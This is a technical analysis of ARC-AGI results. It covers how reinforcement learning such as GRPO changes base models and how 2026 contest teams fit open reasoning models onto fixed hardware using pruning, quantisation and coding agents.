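Small networks initially scored very low on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize measured 2% for HRM on the semi-private tasks, which it did not consider meaningful progress. TRM did better, with 7.8% on the public tasks, but this score was hard to improve by changing the architecture alone. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 with TRM's data and augmentations, about five points more than TRM, but only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. It also reports 53.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for the Universal Reasoning Model, another recursive network.

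More data and longer training seem to help. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* describes a version of TRM that reached about 15% on the public tasks after training for twice as long with re-arc puzzles added. Trelis changed both at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Scores were again lower on hidden tasks. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, started from a version that scored 10% on the public tasks and got 6.67% on the semi-private ones within the contest's limits. The difference is about four tasks out of 120 and could be chance.

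*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which does without a neural network as well. AlexNot searches for short programs, like Greenblatt's method but with no language model to propose them. It mutates programs and selects those that describe the demonstrations most compactly, counting both program length and errors. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public tasks (16 out of 120), using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. That is close to the 12.64% that won third place in the 2025 contest, though on a different set of tasks. AlexNot has no training data that could explain its score, but Case and Danger hand-coded a good deal of knowledge about grids into it.

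Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the contest's live leaderboard. They take this as evidence that the combination beats either part. However, NVARC's winning score of 24.03% was on the private tasks, while the live leaderboard uses the semi-private ones, as Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues explain. Nguyen and Trinh report best scores of 29.86% to 34.86% on the live leaderboard for versions of NVARC's pipeline, so AlexNot may have contributed little to the 31.53%.

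*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest score for a network without pretraining: 35.69% on the 2026 contest's public leaderboard, by a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch. Despite its name, that leaderboard also uses the semi-private tasks. The model therefore slightly outscored the best NVARC version, whose pretrained language model is about 50 times as large. It still scored far below larger pretrained models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 87.22% on the same leaderboard for a system built on an open model with 176 billion parameters.

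Faisal does not name the small model's developers or its training data, and the data affect how good a control it is. For example, *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a 150-million-parameter network trained partly on the puzzles that GPT-4 helped to write for BARC. That network has no pretrained weights, but it still benefits from a pretrained model's knowledge. If the 76-million-parameter model trained on NVARC's 103,000 synthetic puzzles or something similar, its 35.69% score also benefited from a pretrained model's knowledge. Trelis' 15% score is lower and was measured on public tasks, but people wrote all the puzzles and generators used for training.

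## What does reinforcement learning add to a base model?

The ARC contestants trained their models to reproduce known answers, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to turn general models into reasoning models, which were the first general models to do well on ARC.

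### How the training works

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company trained two such models. The simpler one, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model in the strict sense, and went through the same four steps again and again:

1. Take a question whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with one final answer or a coding task with test cases.
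2. Sample 16 answers from the current model, each with its reasoning written out.
3. Score them. A correct final answer earns a reward, and so does putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers. The quality of the reasoning earns nothing.
4. Adjust the weights so that answers that scored above the group's average become more likely and the others less likely.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward *r*_i into an advantage:

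*A*_i = (*r*_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

The update then increases the average over the group of

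min(ρ_i *A*_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*_i) − β KL,

where ρ_i is the answer's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping this ratio to a narrow range removes the incentive for very large changes in a single update, and the KL term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions in this stage, but its answers grew much longer and it increasingly went back over its own steps, often after writing "wait". R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built a second model, R1. For R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on thousands of example conversations before the reinforcement learning, and did more fine-tuning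 and reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1

These are scores on the semi-private tasks:

| Model | Score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 |
| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 |
| o1, low to high effort | 20.5–35% | 7,000–22,000 |
| o3-preview, 6 samples per task | 75.7% | 335,000 |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples per task | 87.5% | 57 million |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% | not reported |
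| Released o3, medium effort | 53% | not reported |

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives no ARC score for DeepSeek-V3-Base or for V3, the chat model built from it. The closest comparison is GPT-4o, another company's model, which scored 5%. If V3 would have scored about the same, reinforcement learning added roughly ten percentage points, with a standard error of about four. DeepSeek's training questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, so some of what the models learned seems to have carried over to ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. R1, which was also trained on example conversations, scored nearly the same as R1-Zero, so those conversations made no measurable difference.

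OpenAI's o3-preview, the version of o3 shown in December 2024, scored far higher, but less of that gain is clearly due to reinforcement learning. ARC Prize's token and sample totals work out to about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the more expensive run used more attempts of about the same length. The 12 points it gained came from sampling and choosing, as in Greenblatt's system, although ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3-preview chose. Even with 1,024 samples, it failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, including some that people find easy.

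OpenAI released a product version of o3 in April 2025. At medium effort it scored 23 points below the cheaper o3-preview run. OpenAI had trained only the preview directly on ARC tasks, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists four other differences. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It could also read images, it had less computation available for each answer, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Each of these changes could have raised or lowered the score, so the effect of the ARC training could be smaller or larger than 23 points.

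The released o3 is also an imperfect control, because its training data probably included the public ARC tasks in text from the web. Its 53% score also counts as failures seven tasks for which it returned no answer. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but it tended to return answers to the easier tasks first. To isolate the effect of ARC training, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, once with the ARC tasks and once without, and draw the same number of samples from both versions.

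### Tests with human baselines in mathematics and science

Unlike ARC, GPQA Diamond tests fields that have professional experts. Its 198 four-choice questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), experts can answer them and most non-experts can't, even with unrestricted use of the internet. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite an OpenAI measurement in which people with PhDs in the relevant field scored 69.7%.

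The usual mathematics test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students that helps decide who qualifies for the national olympiad. It has 30 problems a year. DeepSeek compared its models with the average competitor, who is much better at mathematics than an ordinary student but not as good as the olympiad team.

| Test | Before | After | Method |
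|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 15.6% | R1-Zero, 77.9% | reinforcement learning |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 26.7% | s1, 56.7% | fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, forced longer reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek-V3, 59.1% | R1, 71.5% | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 49.0% | s1, 59.6% | fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, forced longer reasoning |

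R1-Zero is the clearest case of a strict base model passing a human baseline through reinforcement learning alone. It beat the average competitor by a wide margin, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score to 86.7%. How much the training added again depends on which model counts as the base. The gain is 62 points from DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero, but only about 41 from the finished chat model V3 (39.2%) to R1 (79.8%).

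OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73.3% on GPQA Diamond in 2024, above the PhD holders' 69.7%, and o1 reached 77.3%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5%, which is too close to the PhD holders' score to count as a lead, because the standard error on 198 questions is about three points. But V3 had scored more than ten points below the PhD holders, and post-training closed that gap.

Muennighoff and colleagues used far less data and no reinforcement learning of their own. They fine-tuned a Qwen chat model for 26 minutes on 1,000 hard questions, with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Whenever the resulting model, s1, began to end its reasoning early, their software removed the stop marker and appended the word "Wait". Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems solved from 8 of 30 to 15, and the forced extra reasoning raised it to 17.

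Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions were graded correct. The model can't have gained much from the right answers, so it more likely learned to reason at length and applied this to mathematics it had already learned. GPQA scores were harder to raise this way. A Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples from R1 reached 72.6% on AIME but only 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, still below the PhD holders. Perhaps examples of good reasoning can't replace the scientific knowledge stored in a larger model. Akyürek and colleagues found a similarly modest effect from test-time training, which raised scores on BIG-Bench Hard by about seven points.

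Published exams also become less reliable with age. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that scores were substantially lower on the then-new AIME of February 2025 than on exams from 1983 to 2024. By 2026, even small models had little room to improve on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Yang (2026) found in *What Outcome RL Buys* that five reasoning models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters got 85 to 91% of their finished answers right, and therefore added newer contest problems.

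### Do trained models solve new problems?

R1-Zero's improvement on AIME could mean that it learned to solve problems DeepSeek-V3-Base couldn't, or that it now reliably finds solutions the base model found only occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by sampling base and RL-trained models many times and comparing their pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right.

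With one sample per problem, the trained models solved clearly more problems than their base models, but the base models caught up and then overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 samples per problem. Tests on code and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern. During one training run, the share of training problems solved with one sample (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 samples (pass@256) fell.

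An invented example with two problems shows how a model can improve and narrow at once:

| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

GRPO makes such losses possible. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 samples contains no right answer 72% of the time, so the model learns nothing from most of the groups it samples on problem B. But what it learns from problems like A changes how it approaches all problems, including B.

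When *k* is large, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. They found valid reasoning in at least one correct solution for 24 of the 25 very hard problems that the base model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and for five of six on AIME. The results on code are stronger evidence, since a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident. The Trelis result on ARC, where fine-tuning raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@1000, fits the same pattern.

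Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself, but they checked this on only two problems. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every *k*.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions the base model could already find. That is still a large practical gain, since most tests accept only one or two answers. There was also room for much more improvement, since with six different algorithms the trained models' pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

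### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model cannot. Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the set of problems a model can solve. Yang later tested a successor, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the model it started from.

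Yang divided each gain in pass@1 into three parts. The first is finishing, meaning that the model answers before it runs out of tokens. The second is reliability, meaning that it is right more often when it does finish. The third is reach. This is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score on problems where the trained model did the same. For example, suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, for a score of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for a score of 67.5%. Of the 25.5 points gained, 22.5 come from finishing and three from reliability.

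On physics problems, the 20 models gained an average of 2.6 points from reliability, 1.7 from finishing and 0.3 from reach. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. ProRL v2's gain in physics came entirely from finishing. Models trained for longer gained hardly any more from reach.

At a limit of 16,000 tokens, Yang found 128 cases where the trained model solved a problem that its starting model had failed in all eight attempts, but also 153 cases where only the starting model succeeded. The 128 cases alone therefore don't show that training added new ability, since eight samples often miss a problem that a model can solve. When Yang resampled and read 144 apparent successes of the trained models in physics, only 3.5% held up.

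The definition of reach is strict, however. ProRL v2's starting model often ran out of tokens, and problems where this happened don't count as unsolved. Counting the ones it never got right raises ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. More importantly, all 20 models started from reasoning models, which had already learned to think at length, mostly from the output of stronger models. Yang's results therefore show what another round of reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model, but provide little evidence about the much larger step from DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero.

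*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short training mainly taught the model to put its answer in the required format. After progress seemed to stop, another 2,000 updates raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format. A separate check used 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training can therefore improve more than formatting, but these results don't show that it let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

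### A few decisions in each answer

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens what a base model already does. If it does, making the model's likely answers likelier, with no training, should have the same effect. On 120 AIME problems, reinforcement learning had improved a Qwen base model of 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%, but sharpening the base model's probabilities brought no consistent gain. On the easier MATH-500, sharpening helped but recovered only about a fifth of the gain from training.

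They then ran the base and trained models side by side. The base model wrote the answer, except where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, and there the software used the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME:

| Base model with | AIME, pass@1 |
|---|---|
| no help | 10.0% |
| "Alright" forced as the first word | 13.2% |
| "Alright", then its own top choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
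| the trained model's choice where the models differ | 18.4% |
| "Wait" forced by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

Starting the base model's response with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the base model must have had some ability that it didn't normally use. But most of the gain came from later choices that the base model would not have made by itself, and no simple rule reproduced them. Forcing "Wait" into the text cut the score by more than half, although the same word had helped s1. The two experiments inserted the word in different places, and s1 had also learned from 1,000 examples how to continue after such a pause.

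This result complicates the evidence from pass@*k*. At 256 samples, the base and trained models tied at about 61%, which would normally suggest that training had only made the model more reliable. The combination of the two solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were evidently more useful than its own pass@256 showed, because training had also made its answers less varied. Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that training created new solutions, since no finite number of samples can show everything a model can write.

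### Problems the model never solves

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, each answer has zero advantage, so plain reinforcement learning can't start on that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got past this with a stronger teacher model. They sampled their own model 256 times on each problem and picked 20 problems that it solved rarely or narrowly failed to solve. They fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to those 20, then continued with reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times.

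Across five models, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points from the starting models, while the version with a teacher raised it by 9.8 points. A few dozen worked solutions therefore seem to have made more problems learnable, but the gain is not due to reinforcement learning alone.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes lead a model to new solutions without a teacher. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, *f* and *g*, but never showed it the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them. Qu also cites Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to models partway through pretraining and improved their scores at large *k* as well as at *k* = 1. When fine-tuning came first, as is usual, reinforcement learning mainly sharpened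 the model's existing abilities.

Qu attributes these conflicting results to differences in what the models could do beforehand. If a model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them common. If it can do every step but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach it to do so, provided that at least a few attempts succeed. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some models carried out every step reliably but did not improve because they never produced a complete solution. After modest training on worked examples of combining the steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains.

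Many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules, so a model that can apply each rule separately may still fail to solve them. NVARC's synthetic puzzles, built from simpler concepts, may have helped by teaching the model to combine rules, though NVARC used them for fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

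## What did open models reach on fixed hardware in 2026?

By 2026, some reasoning models were free to download and small enough to run in the ARC contest. A year earlier, the contest had allowed too little time for long chains of reasoning, and NVARC won with a small model that produced its answers directly. The 2026 contest on ARC-AGI-2 kept the limits under which Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues had worked: four NVIDIA L4 GPUs and 12 hours for 240 hidden tasks, with no internet access. The two contests are the closest thing ARC has to a controlled experiment, because the hardware, time and benchmark stayed the same while the open models and the engineering around them changed.

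ARC Prize released the results on 4 December 2026. According to Faisal, four teams scored above 85% on the private tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The winning score the year before was 24.03%. Entrants had little chance to tune their systems to the private tasks, since the live leaderboard used the semi-private tasks.

The number of teams also grew, from 1,455 in 2025 by ARC Prize's count to 8,466 across the two 2026 contests, according to Faisal. More entries raise the best score a little through luck alone, but luck can't explain much of a 67-point rise. When Nguyen and Trinh ran identical versions of a system several times, the scores had a standard deviation of only about two points.

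Chen's system is open source, but Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports only its score, not its model or method. Two other entries are better documented. Nguyen and Trinh reached only 56.67%, but they recorded the effects of their changes over 189 runs on the semi-private tasks. Frieder reached 87.22% on the same tasks with one of the models Nguyen and Trinh used.

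### Twelve hours as a budget of tokens

For a reasoning model, the contest's time limit is in effect a limit on tokens. On the four L4s, Qwen3.8-27B generates about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in 12 hours. The 240 tasks contain about 340 test inputs, which leaves about 62,000 tokens for each. Nguyen and Trinh collected the model's correct solutions to public evaluation tasks. Even after they picked the shortest ones, the median length was about 38,000 tokens, so there is time for only one attempt of that length per input.

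They therefore had to cap the length of each attempt. When the model reaches the cap, the software cuts off its reasoning and makes it answer. In a test on the public evaluation tasks with a cap of 64,000 tokens, only 8% of these forced answers were right, compared with 62% of the answers the model reached by itself, partly because the model reasons longer on harder puzzles. A higher cap reduces the number of forced answers, but the program runs out of time before it has tried every puzzle. Two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens scored 26.81% on the semi-private tasks, and two of up to 88,000 scored 18.89%.

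The same model scored 42.4% on these tasks when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it without a time limit. The contest conditions had therefore lowered its score by about 16 points.

### What 189 runs showed about three models

Nguyen and Trinh worked with NVARC's model from the previous contest and two newer reasoning models. These are their scores on the semi-private tasks:

| Model | Step | Score |
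|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model, 4 billion parameters | as released | 28.96% |
| | + fine-tuning on 1,920 real tasks | 31.72% |
| | + better scheduling | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | two long attempts | 26.81% |
| | + fine-tuning on its own correct reasoning | 28.19% |
| | + new inference procedure | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion parameters | complete model | 25.00% |
| | + pruning and a corrected timeout | 44.17% |
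| | + better pruning, prompts and scheduling | 53.33% |
| | + a tool for testing programs | 54.44–56.67% |

The scores for NVARC's model are averages of 4, 22 and 5 runs. Most of the other scores come from single runs, so differences of two or three points between them mean little.

NVARC's model kept its test-time training and its search for candidate grids, which still contributed most of its score. Without them, it reached only 10.42%, even with Qwen3.8-27B choosing between its answers. Fine-tuning on real ARC tasks, including the public evaluation tasks with their answers, then added almost three points. The new schedule started with the puzzles that needed the least compute and gave each one a time limit based on the time remaining. This seemed to add 1.3 points, but the gain could be due to chance.

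Training on synthetic puzzles did not help. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules. A program checked that the rules behaved differently from one another, that each task's pairs ruled out the most similar competing rules, and that 12 simple shortcuts all failed. Every model they trained on synthetic tasks, whether from this generator or their others, scored between 26.5% and 29.3% when run alone, below the average for models trained only on real tasks. In one case, training raised accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%, but the model solved eight of 47 real test inputs, down from nine.

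The model had evidently learned the generator's biases. In the main collection, the output was smaller than the input in 83.5% of the pairs, compared with 23.4% in the public evaluation tasks. The result suggests that adding another 96,000 synthetic puzzles helps little if they don't resemble the test. It doesn't show that synthetic puzzles are useless, since they made up about 90% of the puzzles in NVARC's original training.

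### Fine-tuning a model that already reasons

Nguyen and Trinh fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B using rejection sampling. They had the model attempt puzzles with known answers, kept 1,036 solutions that ended in the right grid, and trained the model on its reasoning from those solutions. With equal token limits, the trained model solved 63 of 172 public test inputs on one attempt each. The original solved between 57 and 64 in different runs, so the training had no measurable effect on accuracy.

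Qwen3.8-27B already reasoned well, so it had little to learn from its own solutions. In the s1 experiment, 1,000 worked solutions nearly doubled a Qwen model's score on a mathematics contest, but that experiment started with a chat model that had not yet learned to reason at length.

Other training data did real damage:

- A version trained on 37,201 examples to give the grid with no reasoning scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks.
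- A version trained partly on explanations of the rules solved nine public test inputs, against 37 for the version trained on its own reasoning. Most of its attempts began with "Solution summary", and none of those were right. The explanations had come from writers who knew the answer, and Nguyen and Trinh suspect that they taught the model to announce a rule without looking for one.
- A version that took a quarter of its examples from other models scored 29.03%, where the version trained on its own reasoning scored 44.03% with identical software. The two training sets differed in other ways as well, and nobody tested which difference mattered.

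### How the inference procedure gained 16 points

Before the 26.81% run, Nguyen and Trinh had found a fault unrelated to reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B often produced its end-of-turn marker in the middle of a thought, so the software returned an empty answer. Blocking the marker raised the number of correct answers from five to eight on 13 test inputs that the model was known to be able to solve.

The later gain, from 28.19% to 44.03%, came mainly from spending tokens better. The final procedure works like this:

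1. Start a first attempt on every test input, with a cap of 56,000 tokens, before starting any second attempt.
2. If the model reaches the cap, end its reasoning inside the same request. The earlier version sent a second request, for which the processors had to read the whole chain of thought again. In a test, this change let the system complete 38% more attempts per hour.
3. After the model has drawn its grid, have it write the rule as a Python function, and run that function on the demonstrations.
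4. If the function reproduces every demonstration, rank its output for the test input above the drawn grid.
5. Use the remaining time for second attempts, with the demonstrations in a different order and a cap of 32,000 tokens.

The Python function also catches copying errors, since a model can infer the right rule and still misplace a cell in a large grid. On the public tasks, 37 of 172 functions passed all their demonstrations, and 27 of those gave the right test output. Using the functions solved nine more test inputs and lost none, and writing them took 4.5% of the tokens. On the semi-private tasks, a version without this step scored 33.61%, and the next version, which included it, scored 37.22%. When the system requested the function separately, the score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%, because reprocessing the reasoning took almost two of the 12 hours.

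The final score of 44.03% is close to the 42.4% that the original model scored without a time limit. Nearly all this work therefore went into recovering accuracy lost to the contest's hardware limits. Anyone with more powerful processors could have got a similar score from the original model.

### Fitting a larger model into memory

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 48 layers contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router picks ten of them for every token. The model uses only about 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters at a time, so it needs little computation for its size. But all the experts still have to be in memory, and on the L4s they left very little room for the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token of every attempt in progress. With all of them loaded, the system could work on at most about 19 attempts at once.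 A simulation by Nguyen and Trinh suggested that nearly half the hidden test inputs would get no answer.

Their remedy was to delete experts. Most of their selections started from public lists based on a method called REAP, which scores expert *j* by

*S*_j = (1/|X_j|) Σ_{x ∈ X_j} *g*_j(*x*) ‖*f*_j(*x*)‖,

where X_j is the set of tokens that the router sent to the expert, *g*_j(*x*) is the weight the router gave it, and ‖*f*_j(*x*)‖ is the size of its output. A high score means that the expert has a strong effect when the router picks it, even if that happens rarely.

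These are the numbers of correct answers out of 246 attempts on public tasks, chosen partly for difficulty:

| Experts kept per layer | Chosen by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | all kept | 78 |
| 384 | REAP | 87 |
| 288 | REAP | 66 |
| 288 | frequency of use on ARC | 58 |
| 288 | REAP, with the least-used experts exchanged | 80 |

Deleting a quarter of the experts did no measurable harm, and the rise from 78 to 87 could be due to chance. Specialising the model by keeping the experts it used most often on ARC puzzles gave the worst result in the comparison.

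This test missed a defect in the list in the last row. In a separate check, 38% of the Python functions written with that list failed to run. Nguyen and Trinh added eight experts per layer, most of them chosen because the router tended to select them for code, and the share that failed to run fell to 5.5%. The final version kept 296 experts per layer and could run 56 attempts at once.

The jump from 25.00% to 44.17% came partly from pruning and partly from fixing a time limit. In the early runs, the software had abandoned and restarted every attempt that took more than two hours, and some needed nearly three. The gain to 53.33% came from several changes made together, including a clearer layout of the grids in the prompt and the better choice of experts. The final version let the model test a program on the demonstrations up to twice before answering. Two runs of that version scored 54.44%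 and 55.28%, and one with a smaller token allowance scored 56.67%, so the effect of this testing is hard to distinguish from noise.

### Frieder's coding agents

Frieder also used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but built the whole system around writing and testing code. The system runs on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Several agents work on a puzzle independently in separate workspaces, where they write, run and change transformation programs. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions. Like the judges in Land's system, it can choose an answer, but it can also revise the candidate grids.

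Running many agents at once takes even more memory than single attempts, so compression had to go further. Frieder combined three techniques:

- **Pruning** removes some of the experts.
- **Quantisation** stores each remaining expert weight in three bits, which allows only eight different values. Nguyen and Trinh had used four bits. For the complete set of experts, the difference is about 15 gigabytes, out of 96 on the four processors.
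- **Distillation** trains the compressed model to reproduce the output of the original, which repairs some of the damage from rounding the weights so coarsely.

Further changes made the agents faster. An agent stops each time it runs code, and ordinary serving software may then have to reprocess its whole history. Nguyen and Trinh had lost two hours this way. Frieder modified the software to keep each agent's state between steps and to move part of the model's memory of earlier text off the graphics processors. A small draft model, trained on records of the agents at work, predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time.

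Frieder also used the same records for reinforcement learning. They contained the exact tokens of each attempt and the probabilities the model had given them. These probabilities are needed to compare the new weights with the ones that produced the attempt, as in the ratio ρ in GRPO. Frieder could therefore train offline, on finished attempts from the system that would run in the contest. Only one of the submissions selected for the ARC-AGI-2 contest used the resulting weights, so reinforcement learning probably improved the score but wasn't the main reason for it. Frieder concludes that no single component was responsible for the score.

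With minor changes, the system also entered the ARC-AGI-3 contest, which allowed one larger graphics processor and nine hours. The agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about a game's rules. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which they can still use after the model's context fills up and restarts. The system does not update its weights in response to the test games, but one selected submission switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard.

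### Better models or better engineering?

A year of further work on the previous winner's model achieved little, with a best score of 34.86%. Scores above 85% in the contest required new models.

Open models improved a great deal over the year. Early in 2026, Imbue measured Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models at the time, at 12.1% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2. By the autumn, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Meta's Muse Spark Open at 57.5% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 78.1%, both without the contest's limits. But NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, another new model tested in the same month, scored 1.9%.

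But the new models scored no higher than the old one until someone engineered a way to run them well. In their first serious runs under contest conditions, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 26.81% and 25.00%, slightly below the 28.96% of NVARC's released system. The year's rise therefore can't be divided between models and engineering, since neither would have raised scores much alone.

The two systems built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next give the best measure of what engineering can add to a given model. With the same hardware, 12 hours and semi-private tasks, Nguyen and Trinh's system scored 56.67% and Frieder's scored 87.22%. The 30-point difference must come from what Frieder did with the model, including further training, which Nguyen and Trinh did not attempt.

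The gain also seems too large to come only from recovering lost computing time, as it did for Qwen3.8-27B. With no time limit, the complete Flash-Next model scored 49.31% on the public tasks in two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens. That score understates the model's ability, because raising the cap from 48,000 to 96,000 tokens increased its correct answers from 16 to 30 on 82 mostly difficult inputs. Still, a gap of 38 points suggests that writing and testing code let the model solve puzzles it would usually fail by reasoning alone. Imbue's search over programs similarly raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 27 points.

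Nobody has run Frieder's agents on an open model from 2025, so it is uncertain how much of this would have worked with one. The closest evidence is from Trelis, which scored 1.67% on the same hardware using Python programs written by a much smaller model.

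## How much does the harness matter in interactive tasks?

A reasoning model can solve a grid puzzle in one long answer, with all its earlier reasoning still in context. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes dozens or hundreds of turns, and the model gives a separate answer at each. How much of its earlier work the model can use on a later turn depends on what the harness kept. Frieder's agents handled this by saving confirmed rules to files. For commercial models, changing what the harness keeps has raised scores by as much as 80 points.

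### How a game is played and scored

In cd82, one of the public games, the player sees a container and a target pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another dips it in paint. To reproduce the target, the player has to turn the container the right way before dipping it. The player has to discover all of this by pressing keys and seeing what changes. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the first level of each game is easy enough that random play occasionally solves it.

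The score rewards using few actions. If *h* is the human baseline for level *l* (the median finisher's count) and *a* is the AI's count, the level score is

*S*_l = min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15),

or zero if the AI doesn't finish the level. A game with *n* levels, of which the AI finishes the first *k*, scores

*E* = min( (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), Σ *l* × *S*_l / (1 + … + *n*) ).

The second term is an average weighted towards later levels, and the first is a ceiling on the score of an unfinished game. Here is an invented game:

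| Level | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (1.56 without the cap) |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 |

The weighted average is 7.95/15, or 53%, which is below the ceiling of 10/15. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. To save money, the official test stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. This has little effect on the score, because finishing the level at that point would earn only 4%.

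### Three kinds of failure

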